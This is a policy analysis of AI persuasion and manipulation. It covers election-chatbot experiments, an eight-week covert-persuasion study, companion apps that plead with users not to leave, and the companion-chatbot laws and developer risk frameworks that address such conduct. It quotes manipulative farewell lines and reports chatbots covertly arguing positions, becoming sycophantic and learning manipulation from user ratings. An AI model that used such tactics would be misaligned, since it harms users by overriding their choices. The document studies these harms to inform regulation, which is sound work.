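### Voters, facts and the line between persuasion and manipulation

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Nature, 2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues asked 2,306 Americans before the 2024 US presidential election how likely they were to vote for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris, then randomly assigned each of them to a chatbot that supported one of the two. The participants knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025), and they exchanged only three rounds of messages with it (Vargiu and Nai, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, 2025).

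*AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that a pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect of advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. A pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points. In similar experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, chatbots moved opponents by about 10 points. About a third of the American effect remained a month later. When the researchers stopped the chatbot from using facts, it became far less persuasive.

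That last result matters for law, because a chatbot that changes minds has not necessarily manipulated anyone. Someone who drops her objection to the bypass after learning three true and relevant facts has used her judgement. A regulator who measured only how far a chatbot moves opinions would count good teaching as harmful. Google DeepMind's finding that manipulative tactics do not consistently predict changed minds also supports measuring manipulation separately from opinion change.

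Still, presenting many facts quickly can also bypass someone's judgement. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues offer several explanations for why more claims persuade more people, but they cannot tell from their data which is right. Each claim may add some weight, or a long list may be more likely to contain the argument that matters to a particular person. In either case people are responding to reasons. But they may also take the length of the list as a sign of a strong case. Hardly anyone could check 37 claims in 14 minutes, or about one every 23 seconds.

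Some of the claims are also wrong. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues rated 81% of claims accurate overall. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the share fell from 78% to 62% when they gave the model the most persuasive instruction, which was to argue with facts and evidence. In the 2026 experiments, people's sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much the partner had made up.

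However, falsehood itself does not seem to persuade people. When Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The errors look more like a by-product of asking for so many facts. A company might call them incidental under Article 5(1)(a), but that would be harder to defend if it knew that its instruction to give many facts lowered accuracy.

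### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

All these experiments put people into a persuasive conversation and paid them to take part. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, wanted to know what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built one with web search, voice input and the other usual features, and registered voters from three American states used it for four weeks to get accustomed to it. The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 of these people into three groups for a further eight weeks:

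- One group's chatbot covertly argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular state payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally.
- A second group used the ordinary chatbot.
- A third group also used the ordinary chatbot, then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

If support for a $1,500 monthly payment is counted as a vote, eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted the vote by about 1 percentage point, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, while the single open conversation shifted it by 21 points. On a more sensitive scale that combined three questions, the covert effect was just detectable, at about a tenth of the effect of the open conversation.

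The covert chatbot seldom had a chance to make arguments about basic income. After five weeks, only a third of its users had encountered the subject, so the researchers added economic news and topic suggestions to every group's app. Even then, 40% of the covert group never saw basic income mentioned. When the chatbot did bring it up, its sentences on the subject totaled a median of 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Users whose earlier chats offered more openings received over twice as many covert arguments as those with the fewest, but were no more persuaded.

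Users were also slightly more likely than the control group to say that the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and less willing to recommend it or keep using it.

This is good evidence against the fear that a company could sway an electorate with a few lines of hidden instructions. It also weakens the case for centring a rule on concealment, because the conversation that changed people's views most was fairly open about its purpose. But the experiment did not compare hidden and open versions of the same argument. The open chatbot said much more, and the researchers measured its effect immediately, whereas the covert arguments could be weeks old by the time their effect was measured. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening for the subject in the last 24 hours, the covert effect was about three times the average, but still less than a third of the open one.

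Several kinds of hidden influence remain untested. The researchers used one political issue and a restrained instruction, and they did not train the model to persuade. The chatbot did not learn from each user's reactions over the eight weeks, so the long-term part of Rosenberg's loop remains an open question. The chatbot also had to bring up the issue itself. When a user asks which phone to buy, a chatbot with a hidden sponsor could favor the sponsor in its answer without changing the subject. An assistant could also leave out inconvenient facts, which would add nothing to the conversation for users to notice.

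### A weekly update and an eight-week study

Velez and colleagues began the covert treatment on 5 August 2026 and dated their paper 25 November, 16 weeks later. But a company can change a chatbot in a day. OpenAI began withdrawing the sycophantic GPT-4o update within days of releasing it, before a study like this could have produced results.

Suppose a chatbot has 500 million weekly users, as ChatGPT did at the time of that incident, and its developer releases an update to everyone each Monday. Researchers start studying the first update the day it comes out, follow participants for six weeks and then take two more weeks to analyze the data.

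| Time since the first update | People it has reached | Later updates | What the study can report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 500 million | 0 | Nothing |
| 6 weeks | At least 500 million | 5 | Nothing, though the data are complete |
| 8 weeks | At least 500 million | 7 | The effect of a version that seven others have followed |

The update reaches all 500 million weekly users seven weeks before the study can produce results. A fault that harmed one user in 10,000 would harm 50,000 people.

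Small effects add to the difficulty because detecting them requires large studies. Velez and colleagues had 2,566 people in their main comparison and could not distinguish a 1-point shift in votes from zero. To detect such a shift reliably, by the usual statistical standards, they would have needed roughly 37,000 people, about 14 times as many.

An old study will sometimes still apply after a minor update, but a result for one model is weak evidence about its successor. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found a 3.5-point difference in persuasiveness between the August 2024 and March 2025 versions of GPT-4o, which they believed to be the same size. The newer version was more persuasive and less accurate. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) also found differences among seven leading models in experiments with 19,145 people.

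Some human studies take only weeks. For *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) collected data from 1,500 people in six days and finished the paper 13 days later. A developer could run a similar test before a major release and delay the release by only a week or two. The test would measure the effect of a single conversation but miss dependence, drifting preferences and anything else that takes weeks to develop.

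A developer could test for slow effects during the release by giving the update to a random 1% of users and comparing them with everyone else. This would expose 5 million people, far more than a study needs, and the other 99% would have to wait eight weeks, which few companies would accept for a weekly update. Keeping 1% on the old version instead would avoid the delay, but the developer would then discover a harm only after nearly everyone had been exposed to it.

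### Does it help to know that one is talking to an AI?

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required providers to ensure that people know when they are talking to an AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested whether telling people this reduces a chatbot's influence. Their British participants talked to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies on behalf of a campaign. One group saw no label. Another saw a prominent notice, before and during the chat, that the content was AI-generated. A third saw the same notice together with the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would defend and the order to conceal its aim.

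Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a label and by 13.1 with the AI label, which is practically the same. It rose by 6.3 with the instructions, about half as much.

The label probably failed because it told people nothing new. At least 98% of each group, including those who saw no label, said afterwards that they had talked to an AI. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) found that labels also failed to make written messages less persuasive. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing* that most of the study's more than 1,500 American participants believed the labels. Labels work better on images in social media feeds. In the two experiments of *Labeling AI-generated media online*, they made people less likely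 to believe what a fabricated picture implied, presumably because many viewers had not realised it was fabricated.

By contrast, the review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes research in which an "AI-written" label made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive. But Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes experiments in which people were more open to an opposing view when they thought it came from an AI.

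More specific warnings do not always help either. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), telling people that a chatbot was sycophantic made them trust it less but had limited effect on whether its advice swayed them. The successful disclosure may have worked because it told people which position the chatbot would push and how, so they knew what to argue against. People who received it did report more counterarguing.

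The halved effect also qualifies the finding by Velez and colleagues that covert persuasion rarely has an opportunity to occur in everyday use. Once a persuasive conversation is under way, hiding the chatbot's instructions can roughly double its effect. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore suggest adding a duty to disclose intent, modelled on the EU's regulation on political advertising, which requires advertisements to name their sponsors. They caution that disclosures may have less effect as people get used to them, and that deployers could lie, so disclosures would have to be binding and auditable.

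Such a disclosure duty would suit a campaign's chatbot or a hidden sponsor, but it would not address manipulation that a model has learned as a side effect of optimisation, because the developer never asked for it and would have nothing to disclose.

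## Emotional dependence and the laws on companion chatbots

The company that runs a companion chatbot mainly gains the user's time and subscription, and many users give both gladly. The chatbot often has no opinion to promote and no sponsor to disclose. Suppose a widower talks to a companion app for an hour most evenings. He knows it is software. He says it helps him, and he may well be right. When he writes that he is going to bed, the chatbot replies that it needs him and asks him not to go, and he usually stays a little longer.

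### Dependence, enjoyment, habit and support

A working definition of emotional dependence is reliance on a chatbot for comfort or company that a person finds hard to reduce even when it harms their sleep, finances or other relationships. This differs from enjoyment, habit and useful support. Someone who only enjoys a companion chatbot may spend as many hours on it but will stop to have dinner with a friend. Someone with a habit may open the app on the bus every morning but will read the news instead if the app is down. A person who gets useful support may rely on the chatbot heavily for months after someone close to them dies, then need it less.

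Hours of use therefore don't show whether someone is dependent. Better evidence would be how the widower copes when the service is down for a week, whether he has tried and failed to cut back, and whether he sees fewer people than a year ago. The company might be able to learn the first two from its logs, but not the third.

His report that the companion helps should count, but it is about the companion as a whole. He has never tried a version that listens for an hour and then says goodnight. Some people may like to feel needed, and an app could offer that as a setting, but he did not ask for it.

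### What companion apps reply to "goodbye"

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied what happens when users end a conversation with a chatbot. They first checked whether users say goodbye, and found a farewell in between 11.5% and 23.2% of the conversations in each of three collections. Longer conversations were more likely to contain one.

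The researchers then had GPT-4o play the user on six popular apps. After four exchanges it sent a goodbye, and two of the researchers classified the app's reply, with 200 replies collected from each app. On five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies were manipulative; the share ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The most common kind told the user that they were leaving too soon. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellness, produced no manipulative replies, so a companion app can evidently operate without them. The audit can't show whether the other companies instructed their models to give such replies or the models had learned to give them.

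To measure the effect, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie and then say goodbye. Jessie answered with either a neutral reply or one of five manipulative replies taken from the audit. Participants could then leave at once or continue for up to ten minutes.

| Jessie's reply | Average further time | Average further messages |
|---|---|---|
| A neutral goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
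| "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
| A complaint that the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| A demand for an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| A role-played grab at the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.6 |

The paper's headline figure is that manipulative farewells raised engagement by up to 14 times. That fits the number of messages better than the time spent, which rose about sixfold at most. Pleading added 26 seconds. If it had the same effect on the widower every night, he would lose just over two and a half hours a year.

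Curiosity explained much of why people stayed when the chatbot hinted that it had more to say, and anger helped explain why they answered its other replies. Enjoyment did not explain why they stayed. In 250 conversations that continued after the goodbye, three quarters of the participants repeated that they were leaving. Many did so politely, including one who offered to come back after eight o'clock.

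In a further experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and imagined that they used the app. Pleading made them more inclined to quit the app and criticise it to others. The hint had neither effect, although readers found it more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to drop the pleading but not the hint, which is the most effective reply. A regulator who relied on complaints would probably receive few about the hint.

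These results don't measure dependence, because the participants were paid and met Jessie only once. The hint worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen, so it doesn't require an established bond. Pleading may work differently on someone who has talked to the same character for two years.

### Companion use and wellbeing

The evidence on whether companion chatbots make people better off is mixed. De Freitas and colleagues cite their own earlier work, which found that companions relieved loneliness. In one study from that work, 314 people talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes a day, but only for a week.

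Fang and colleagues (2025), at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, ran a four-week randomised trial with 981 people. They varied whether the chatbot used text or voice and what participants talked to it about. Participants who used it more each day tended to report more loneliness, more emotional dependence and less contact with other people. But the researchers did not assign the amount of use, so loneliness may have led people to use the chatbot more, rather than the reverse. Because every group had a chatbot, the trial also can't show whether participants would have been better off without one.

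Surveys are more positive. Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* cites a study in which nearly one in five American adolescents and young adults had asked chatbots for mental health advice, and 91.7% of those had found it helpful. Like the widower's account, this shows that users were satisfied, but not what would have happened without the chatbots.

On this evidence, a ban on companion chatbots for adults would be hard to justify. The case against manipulative farewells is much stronger, because these messages keep users in the conversation when they have just said they want to leave, without increasing their enjoyment.

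### Twelve American state laws

By September 2026, twelve American states had passed laws on companion chatbots, according to *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. All twelve require companies to tell users they are talking to an AI, and to have a protocol for detecting talk of suicide or self-harm and referring users to help. The widower already knows he is talking to software, and the protocol would help him only in a crisis.

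Ten of the twelve laws, all except Rhode Island's and the one New York passed in 2025, give minors extra protection. Most require "reasonable measures" against harms such as sexual content, rewards for continued use and emotional manipulation. Just Security notes that the tactics covered in Oregon and Washington include messages that simulate abandonment. From January, a 17-year-old in Oregon will have some protection against the kind of message the widower gets every night, but that protection won't extend to the widower because he is an adult.

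California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires companies to disclose that a chatbot is not human whenever a reasonable person might think it is. It also requires safeguards against suicide and self-harm content and, for users the company knows to be minors, a break reminder every three hours and safeguards against sexual material. None of these duties deals with dependence. Users can sue under SB 243, but only the attorney general can enforce New York's 2025 law, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*. In September 2026 California added a law that requires companies to assess their chatbots' risks to children and submit to independent audits, according to Levy's *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026).

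Connecticut law prohibits companies from offering a companion chatbot to anyone under 18 "if it is reasonably foreseeable that" it "is capable of" certain harmful interactions, such as encouraging self-harm or disordered eating (quoted in DLA Piper (2026)). A violation doesn't require proof that the company intended the behaviour or that a child was harmed. Taken literally, "capable of" would exclude almost every chatbot, since a determined user can get most language models to say almost anything. The words "reasonably foreseeable" don't narrow the rule much, because companies know this. A court would probably have to consider how easily an ordinary teenager could prompt the behaviour.

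Colorado requires companies to protect teenagers against "simulated emotional dependence" (Colorado Department of Law, 2026). This most naturally means that a chatbot must not act as if it depended on the user, for example by pleading, but it could also mean that a chatbot must not make the user dependent on it. Pleading does not always make users dependent, and a chatbot can create dependence just by being endlessly patient and agreeable. An amendment proposed in the Colorado General Assembly would have required the attorney general to clarify the phrase. The attorney general has since proposed rules on companies' duties to protect users and report annually, and scheduled a hearing for 26 October 2026 (Colorado Department of Law, *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking*, 2026).

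### New York's list of restricted features

On 28 October 2026 New York's governor signed a second law, S9051B, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. It uses a different technique, a list of outputs that a chatbot may not produce for minors. The text, New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026), has twelve entries. Among them are outputs that:

- suggest that the chatbot is human, is alive or has human emotions;
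- imply a personal relationship with the user;
- present personal opinions or make emotional appeals;
- flatter the user;
- use health or personal information that the user gave more than twelve hours ago or in an earlier session;
- encourage secrecy, isolation or avoidance of professional help.

The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation and does not have to prove intent, a distorted decision or harm. A transcript may be enough to prove a violation, because the law applies to outputs "at any point" in an interaction. The chatbot message "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" would probably match the first three entries above.

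However, a list covers only what its drafters thought of, and on its face this one seems to miss the most effective tactic in the 2025 experiment. The reply "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" kept people longer than any other, but it contains no claim of feelings and no flattery. The entry on engagement applies only where engagement overrides the chatbot's safety guardrails. A lawyer could argue that the hint implies a personal relationship, and the attorney general can add features that simulate companionship to the list.

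The law covers any generative AI system that people talk to in ordinary language and that gives ongoing, adaptive responses, including general-purpose assistants. It exempts internal business tools, as well as customer service, research and technical tools that can't discuss anything else. A company must also check a user's age before offering the listed features. The widower will therefore get the restricted version until he proves that he is an adult, after which the company may let the chatbot plead with him again.

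### China's rules on human-like AI services

China's Interim Measures, in force since 15 July 2026, also protect adults. They apply to services that imitate a person's character and way of talking and offer the public continuing emotional interaction. They exclude customer service, work assistants and study tools unless these involve such interaction. The Measures define the prohibited conduct in several ways, according to City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a complete Japanese translation.

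Article 8 forbids providers from pandering to users so much that they induce emotional dependence and damage users' real relationships. It also forbids psychological manipulation that leads users into unreasonable decisions and harms their interests. Both bans mention harm but not intent, so an authority might have to show that the widower sees less of his family. Article 10 forbids providers from making dependence or the replacement of social contact a goal of the service.

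Article 19 is simpler because nobody has to decide whether the user is dependent or the chatbot is manipulative. When a user asks to leave, by a button, a voice command or a keyword, the provider must stop promptly and must not obstruct the exit by continuing the conversation. If "I'm off to bed" counts as asking to leave, the rule would cover a chatbot that hints it has one more thing to say as well as one that pleads with the user to stay.

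A provider that notices signs of excessive dependence must also remind the user prominently that the content comes from an AI. Everyone gets a reminder after every two hours of continuous use, but the widower's sessions are never that long. Minors may not have virtual partners or relatives, and those under 14 need a parent's consent for other human-like services. Providers must submit a safety assessment before launch, and again when they reach a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users.

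Fines under China's rules are small, at most 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) even when someone's life or health has been harmed, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). An order to stop the service is a more serious threat to providers.

Just Security reports that Doubao and Qwen, with roughly 345 million and 166 million monthly users, shut down their user-built characters around the day the rules took effect, before anyone had ordered them to. Users had about ten days' notice. Some lost characters that they had modelled on dead relatives or had come to regard as partners. The Measures do not ban such characters for adults, but their vague scope made removal the safe choice. A sudden shutdown presumably hurts dependent users most, so a rule against dependence should specify how companies must wind down such a service.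 The Measures require only advance notice where possible.

Two Chinese scholars, 董 and 汪 (2026), also criticise the drafting in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*. They find the key concepts unclear and the test for vulnerable groups too crude, and propose taking a user's mental state into account. The Measures give special protection based on age, so the widower receives it only if he is old, regardless of his bereavement.

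| Law | Whom it protects against emotional manipulation | Must anyone show intent or harm? | What adults get |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | Nobody specifically | Not to show that a notice or protocol is missing | Disclosure, suicide and self-harm safeguards |
| Connecticut | Minors | No, only a foreseeable capability | Disclosure, crisis protocol |
| Colorado | Minors | Unclear until "simulated emotional dependence" has a settled meaning | Disclosure, crisis protocol |
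| New York, S9051B | Minors, and others until they pass an age check | No, only a listed output | Nothing further after the age check |
| China | Everyone, with more for minors and older people | Damage under Article 8, neither under Article 19 | Bans on inducing dependence and obstructing exit, reminders |

American adults can still rely on general consumer law. In October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws, alleging among other things that it had deceived adults. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the EU AI Act's ban covers a companion chatbot only if the dependence it creates is likely to cause significant harm.

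### Objections and replies

Most of the objections concern New York's list. CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, argued that the bill's "vague and subjective definitions" would discourage companies from offering young people useful AI. The Future of Privacy Forum asks whether a chatbot may tell a child "I'm proud of you for telling me that" or whether this is forbidden flattery (Brinsa, 2026, in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*). The attorney general could settle many such cases by publishing examples, since the law allows further rules.

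The entry on memory is already fairly clear, so clearer wording would not fix it. In another of the Forum's examples, a child mentions a peanut allergy and asks the next day about a chocolate bar that contains peanuts. The law may stop the chatbot from using the earlier conversation to warn the child. An exception for safety would solve this with little downside.

Tech:NYC, whose members include Google and Meta, says that companies may have to restrict tutoring, homework help and coding assistants. CCIA wanted the law to cover only children under 13. Supporters can reply that a chatbot can tutor without claiming to have feelings. That reply works for most of the listed features, but less well for memory, because a tutor should remember what a pupil finds difficult. It is not obvious whether a weakness in algebra counts as a "personal" matter.

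Age checks affect all users, not only children. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, opposes them and proposes that parents mark a child's device once, so that apps can read the signal without collecting more data. To limit the intrusion, New York requires companies to offer at least one method that either does not rely on government identification or keeps the user anonymous to them, and generally to delete the data afterwards. Ambrose's proposal protects privacy better, but it does not protect children whose parents never set the signal. Strict identification also misses some children, as in China, where minors get around it by registering with an adult's identity or phone number.

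Tech:NYC also raises the First Amendment, which protects speech from government restriction in the United States. No court has yet ruled on S9051B. The entry on personal opinions looks the most vulnerable to a challenge, because it forbids a chatbot from giving a 17-year-old its opinion of a novel, even when asked. The state could more easily defend the entries on self-harm and secrecy, which address more specific dangers.

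Another objection to rules for adults is that they should be free to choose their own companions. *价值嵌入与程序防御* (辛, 2026) compares American laws with a draft of China's Measures and finds that the American approach leaves artificial intimacy to the user's choice except in extremes such as suicide. Respect for that choice is a good reason not to forbid the widower his companion or make him prove that it is good for him. But it does little to justify letting the companion plead with him to stay after he has chosen to go to bed. A rule like Article 19 would require the company to respect his decision to leave, but would not help him if the companion made him dependent during the hour before.

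## Large-scale manipulation as a risk frontier developers must assess

The laws on companion chatbots regulate products. The EU's AI Act also regulates the underlying models, because a fault in one model can reach every product that uses it. Article 55 requires frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, to evaluate those models, assess and mitigate "systemic risks", report serious incidents and keep the models secure. It does not prohibit manipulation.

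A systemic risk is a large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because they could foreseeably harm public health, fundamental rights or society as a whole, among other things. As the European Commission explains, the Act presumes that a model is capable enough to fall in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The small model that learned to exploit dependent users in the 2024 experiments took far fewer. A companion app running on a model of that size would normally involve no Article 55 duties.

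### The Code of Practice and its signatories

Thirteen independent experts drafted a voluntary code that explains how to meet these duties, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. In *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues name four risks that signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; large cyber-attacks; and harmful manipulation. A company can use the Code to demonstrate compliance with the Act, but following it is not conclusive proof.

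The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, which covers manipulation. Meta declined to sign (Bertuzzi, 2025, *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*), and no major Chinese developer is on the list. Companies that have not signed still have the Article 55 duties if their models are capable enough, but they must demonstrate compliance another way and are not committed to the Code's list of risks. The Commission has been able to fine model providers since 2 August 2026.

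### From identifying a risk to reporting it

Signatories must complete a full assessment before they release a model. The last column of the table applies each step to a hypothetical general-purpose assistant.

| Step | What the company must do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Identify | Include the four listed risks and search for others | Include harmful manipulation, and ask whether the assistant could damage public mental health |
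| Build scenarios | Describe how each risk could lead to harm | A campaign uses the model to write to millions of voters |
| Evaluate | Gather outside evidence, test the model, and estimate the probability and severity of harm | Run simulated conversations and experiments with volunteers |
| Decide | Compare the results with criteria set in advance, leaving a safety margin | Find that the model comes too close to the highest acceptable level |
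| Mitigate | Reduce the risk and assess it again, or hold the model back | Retrain the model, or release it to a few vetted customers first |
| Report | Give the AI Office the results, with random samples from each test, and the reasons for going ahead | Explain why the remaining risk to voters is acceptable |

The fourth step is the hardest to apply to manipulation. For each of the four listed risks, a company must define measurable tiers, including at least one that its model has not reached. For other risks, it may choose different criteria if tiers don't suit them. The Code requires companies to define tiers by what a model can do (its capabilities), and they may also include what it tends to do (its propensities).

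Risk tiers based only on capability can miss manipulation that is a side effect of training. The model in the 2024 experiments could presumably have written a manipulative reply before anyone trained it on user feedback. Training changed how often it did so, and to whom. A developer using such tiers might have put the model in the same tier before and after training.

Updates raise a similar problem. A company must repeat the full assessment before releasing a change if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the change seriously undermines its reasons for accepting the risk. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 might not have met that condition, because OpenAI's automated tests looked good. The Code also relaxes some duties, such as outside evaluation, for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. To qualify, the new model must score no higher on quick benchmarks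 of the risk, and the company must know of no difference that could foreseeably make it more dangerous. The second condition matters more for manipulation, because benchmarks mostly missed the harmful behaviour in the 2024 experiments. A company that had just started training on thumbs-up ratings should find that condition hard to meet.

### What the Code means by harmful manipulation

The Code defines harmful manipulation as risks from enabling the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs". The distortion must target large populations or high-stakes decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting.

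"Enabling" also appears in the definitions of the weapons and cyber-attack risks. The word suggests that a person or organization, such as a government running thousands of fake accounts, uses the model against other people.

The Code does not define "distortion", but persuading people with true and relevant facts can't by itself count as distortion. The wording is broader than the ban in Article 5 in one respect, because it covers beliefs as well as behaviour. Nobody has to show that a false belief led to a decision, or that it seriously harmed a particular person.

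The definition sets no minimum number for "large populations". "High-stakes decision-makers" would cover a model that misleads a single finance minister or general. One ordinary person is neither, so the definition does not cover a chatbot that persuades a pensioner to give away their savings, although Article 5 might.

The definition also mentions people who are unaware of the influence or "cannot reasonably detect" it. This phrase follows the word "particularly", so hidden influence is an especially serious case, but influence doesn't have to be hidden to meet the definition. That seems wise, given how little the covert chatbot achieved in the eight-week experiment.

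Finally, the definition refers to harm to democratic processes. It could therefore cover the popular assistant that quietly leaves out facts favouring one party, a case Article 5 seems to miss. The consequence would be milder, since the developer would only have to assess the risk and keep it acceptable.

### Is unintended manipulation included?

A company could read this definition as covering only deliberate campaigns. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets a different part of the Code by its ordinary meaning, its surrounding text and its purpose. These three methods don't all lead to the same reading of "strategic distortion".

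The ordinary meaning of "strategy" and "targeting" favours the company, because both words normally imply intent. A chatbot that has learned to plead with lonely users at bedtime has no plan for the population as a whole. The company could also argue that a model's own misbehaviour seems to belong under "loss of control", where the Code mentions deception and misalignment.

But loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. OpenAI could do all three with the sycophantic GPT-4o, and it restored the previous version within days. If harmful manipulation covered only deliberate campaigns, a model like this one would fall under neither risk.

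Most of the surrounding text favours the broader reading. An appendix's list of sources of systemic risk includes a model's tendency to use its capabilities harmfully, "e.g. to manipulate or deceive". Deception is one of the three methods in the definition of harmful manipulation, and the glossary defines it as model behaviour that "systematically" produces false beliefs in others, which requires no intention. Signatories must also interpret doubtful points in the appendix in good faith, considering how probable and severe the harm is, and a false belief does the same damage whether a campaign or a training method produced it.

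The broader reading therefore seems better. Distortion can be strategic if it follows a systematic pattern that serves some objective, which is close to how the Commission reads "purposefully" in Article 5. If a chatbot with 500 million users manipulates the most susceptible 2% of them, it affects 10 million people, which is surely a large population.

The company could also argue that unintended manipulation is not a systemic risk, because such a risk must be specific to the most capable models, and small models have also learned to manipulate from user feedback. A better reply is that a highly capable model attracts far more users and can hold longer and more convincing conversations, so the risk it poses is different in kind from that of a small model in a laboratory. Replying only that the Code already treats harmful manipulation as systemic would assume that harmful manipulation includes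 unintended manipulation, which is the point in dispute.

Even if the company won this argument, it would still have to look for risks beyond the four listed. The Code's examples of these other risks include risks to public mental health, a category that fits emotional dependence better than "strategic distortion" does. But the company would then decide for itself whether the risk was systemic, and it could avoid defining measurable risk tiers. The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years, and adding one sentence about manipulation learned in training would settle the question.

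### Google's critical capability level

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, sets "critical capability levels", thresholds at which a model could cause severe harm without safeguards. A model reaches the level for manipulation if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in certain high-stakes contexts, and this could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale compared with a world without generative AI. Google describes the level as exploratory and says it may change substantially.

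The level belongs to Google's misuse category, which covers people who use a model to cause harm. Google considers a model's propensities in a separate misalignment category, but the threshold there concerns models that might undermine human control. A chatbot that manipulates users because training on their ratings rewarded manipulation, but that Google can still retrain at any time, doesn't fit well in either category.

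Google recommends a moderate level of security against theft of a model that reaches the manipulation threshold. It argues against more expensive protection because the harm would develop more slowly than in some other scenarios and because society can defend itself. This argument has some merit, since a stolen model would need time to change a country's opinions, and journalists, platforms and political opponents could respond. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, most of AI's effect on opinion also faded within months.

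However, slow harm can be harder to notice, as the video app's small weekly shifts were. Google's argument also concerns only how well to guard a model against theft, so it is no reason to worry less about what the model does in Google's own products.

In April 2026 Google added "tracked capability levels" to its safety framework for harm that is significant but not severe. It set these levels for weapons and misalignment, but not for manipulation. If a model reaches none of the framework's levels, Google considers the model's risk acceptable under the framework. Manipulation that does significant but not severe harm would therefore not delay a release under the framework, though Google's other safety policies might still address it.

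### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its voluntary policy on severe risks, no longer treats manipulation as a risk category. Critics say OpenAI "quietly dropped" the category in April 2025, according to Marchetti's *OpenAI Publishes Frontier Governance Framework Aligning with California and EU AI Regulations*.

OpenAI addressed manipulation again in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how the company complies with Californian and EU rules. The framework lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks. Its definition is narrower than the Code's. It refers to the distortion of behaviour but not of beliefs, and its examples are influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns.

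For each of the other three risks, OpenAI describes three tiers and estimates how probable and severe the harm is. It does neither for manipulation, and calls its approach exploratory. This appears to fall short of the Code, which requires measurable tiers for all four risks. The Code also requires an estimate of the harm, although a single word such as "moderate" can be enough. The document is a public summary, so the version OpenAI gave the AI Office may contain more.

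OpenAI explains the difference by saying that many of these risks are best handled by measures such as monitoring after release, rather than testing beforehand. This is convincing for influence operations. A post attacking a new tax looks the same whether a student or a foreign intelligence service asked for it, and the campaign becomes visible only when someone compares many accounts. The reasoning is much weaker for manipulation that a model has learned in training, because that behaviour exists before release and a developer can look for it with matched pairs of simulated users. Monitoring would find it only after it had affected real people.

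Anthropic also has two documents. The thresholds in its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and automated research, but not manipulation. Its Frontier Compliance Framework, written for regulators, covers manipulation. *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) does not mention manipulation among the risks, but a summary from July 2026 does, so Anthropic seems to have added or emphasised it later. At both companies, manipulation appears in the document for regulators but not among the main thresholds of the voluntary policy. This suggests the Code has had some effect, although a company could have included manipulation for other reasons.

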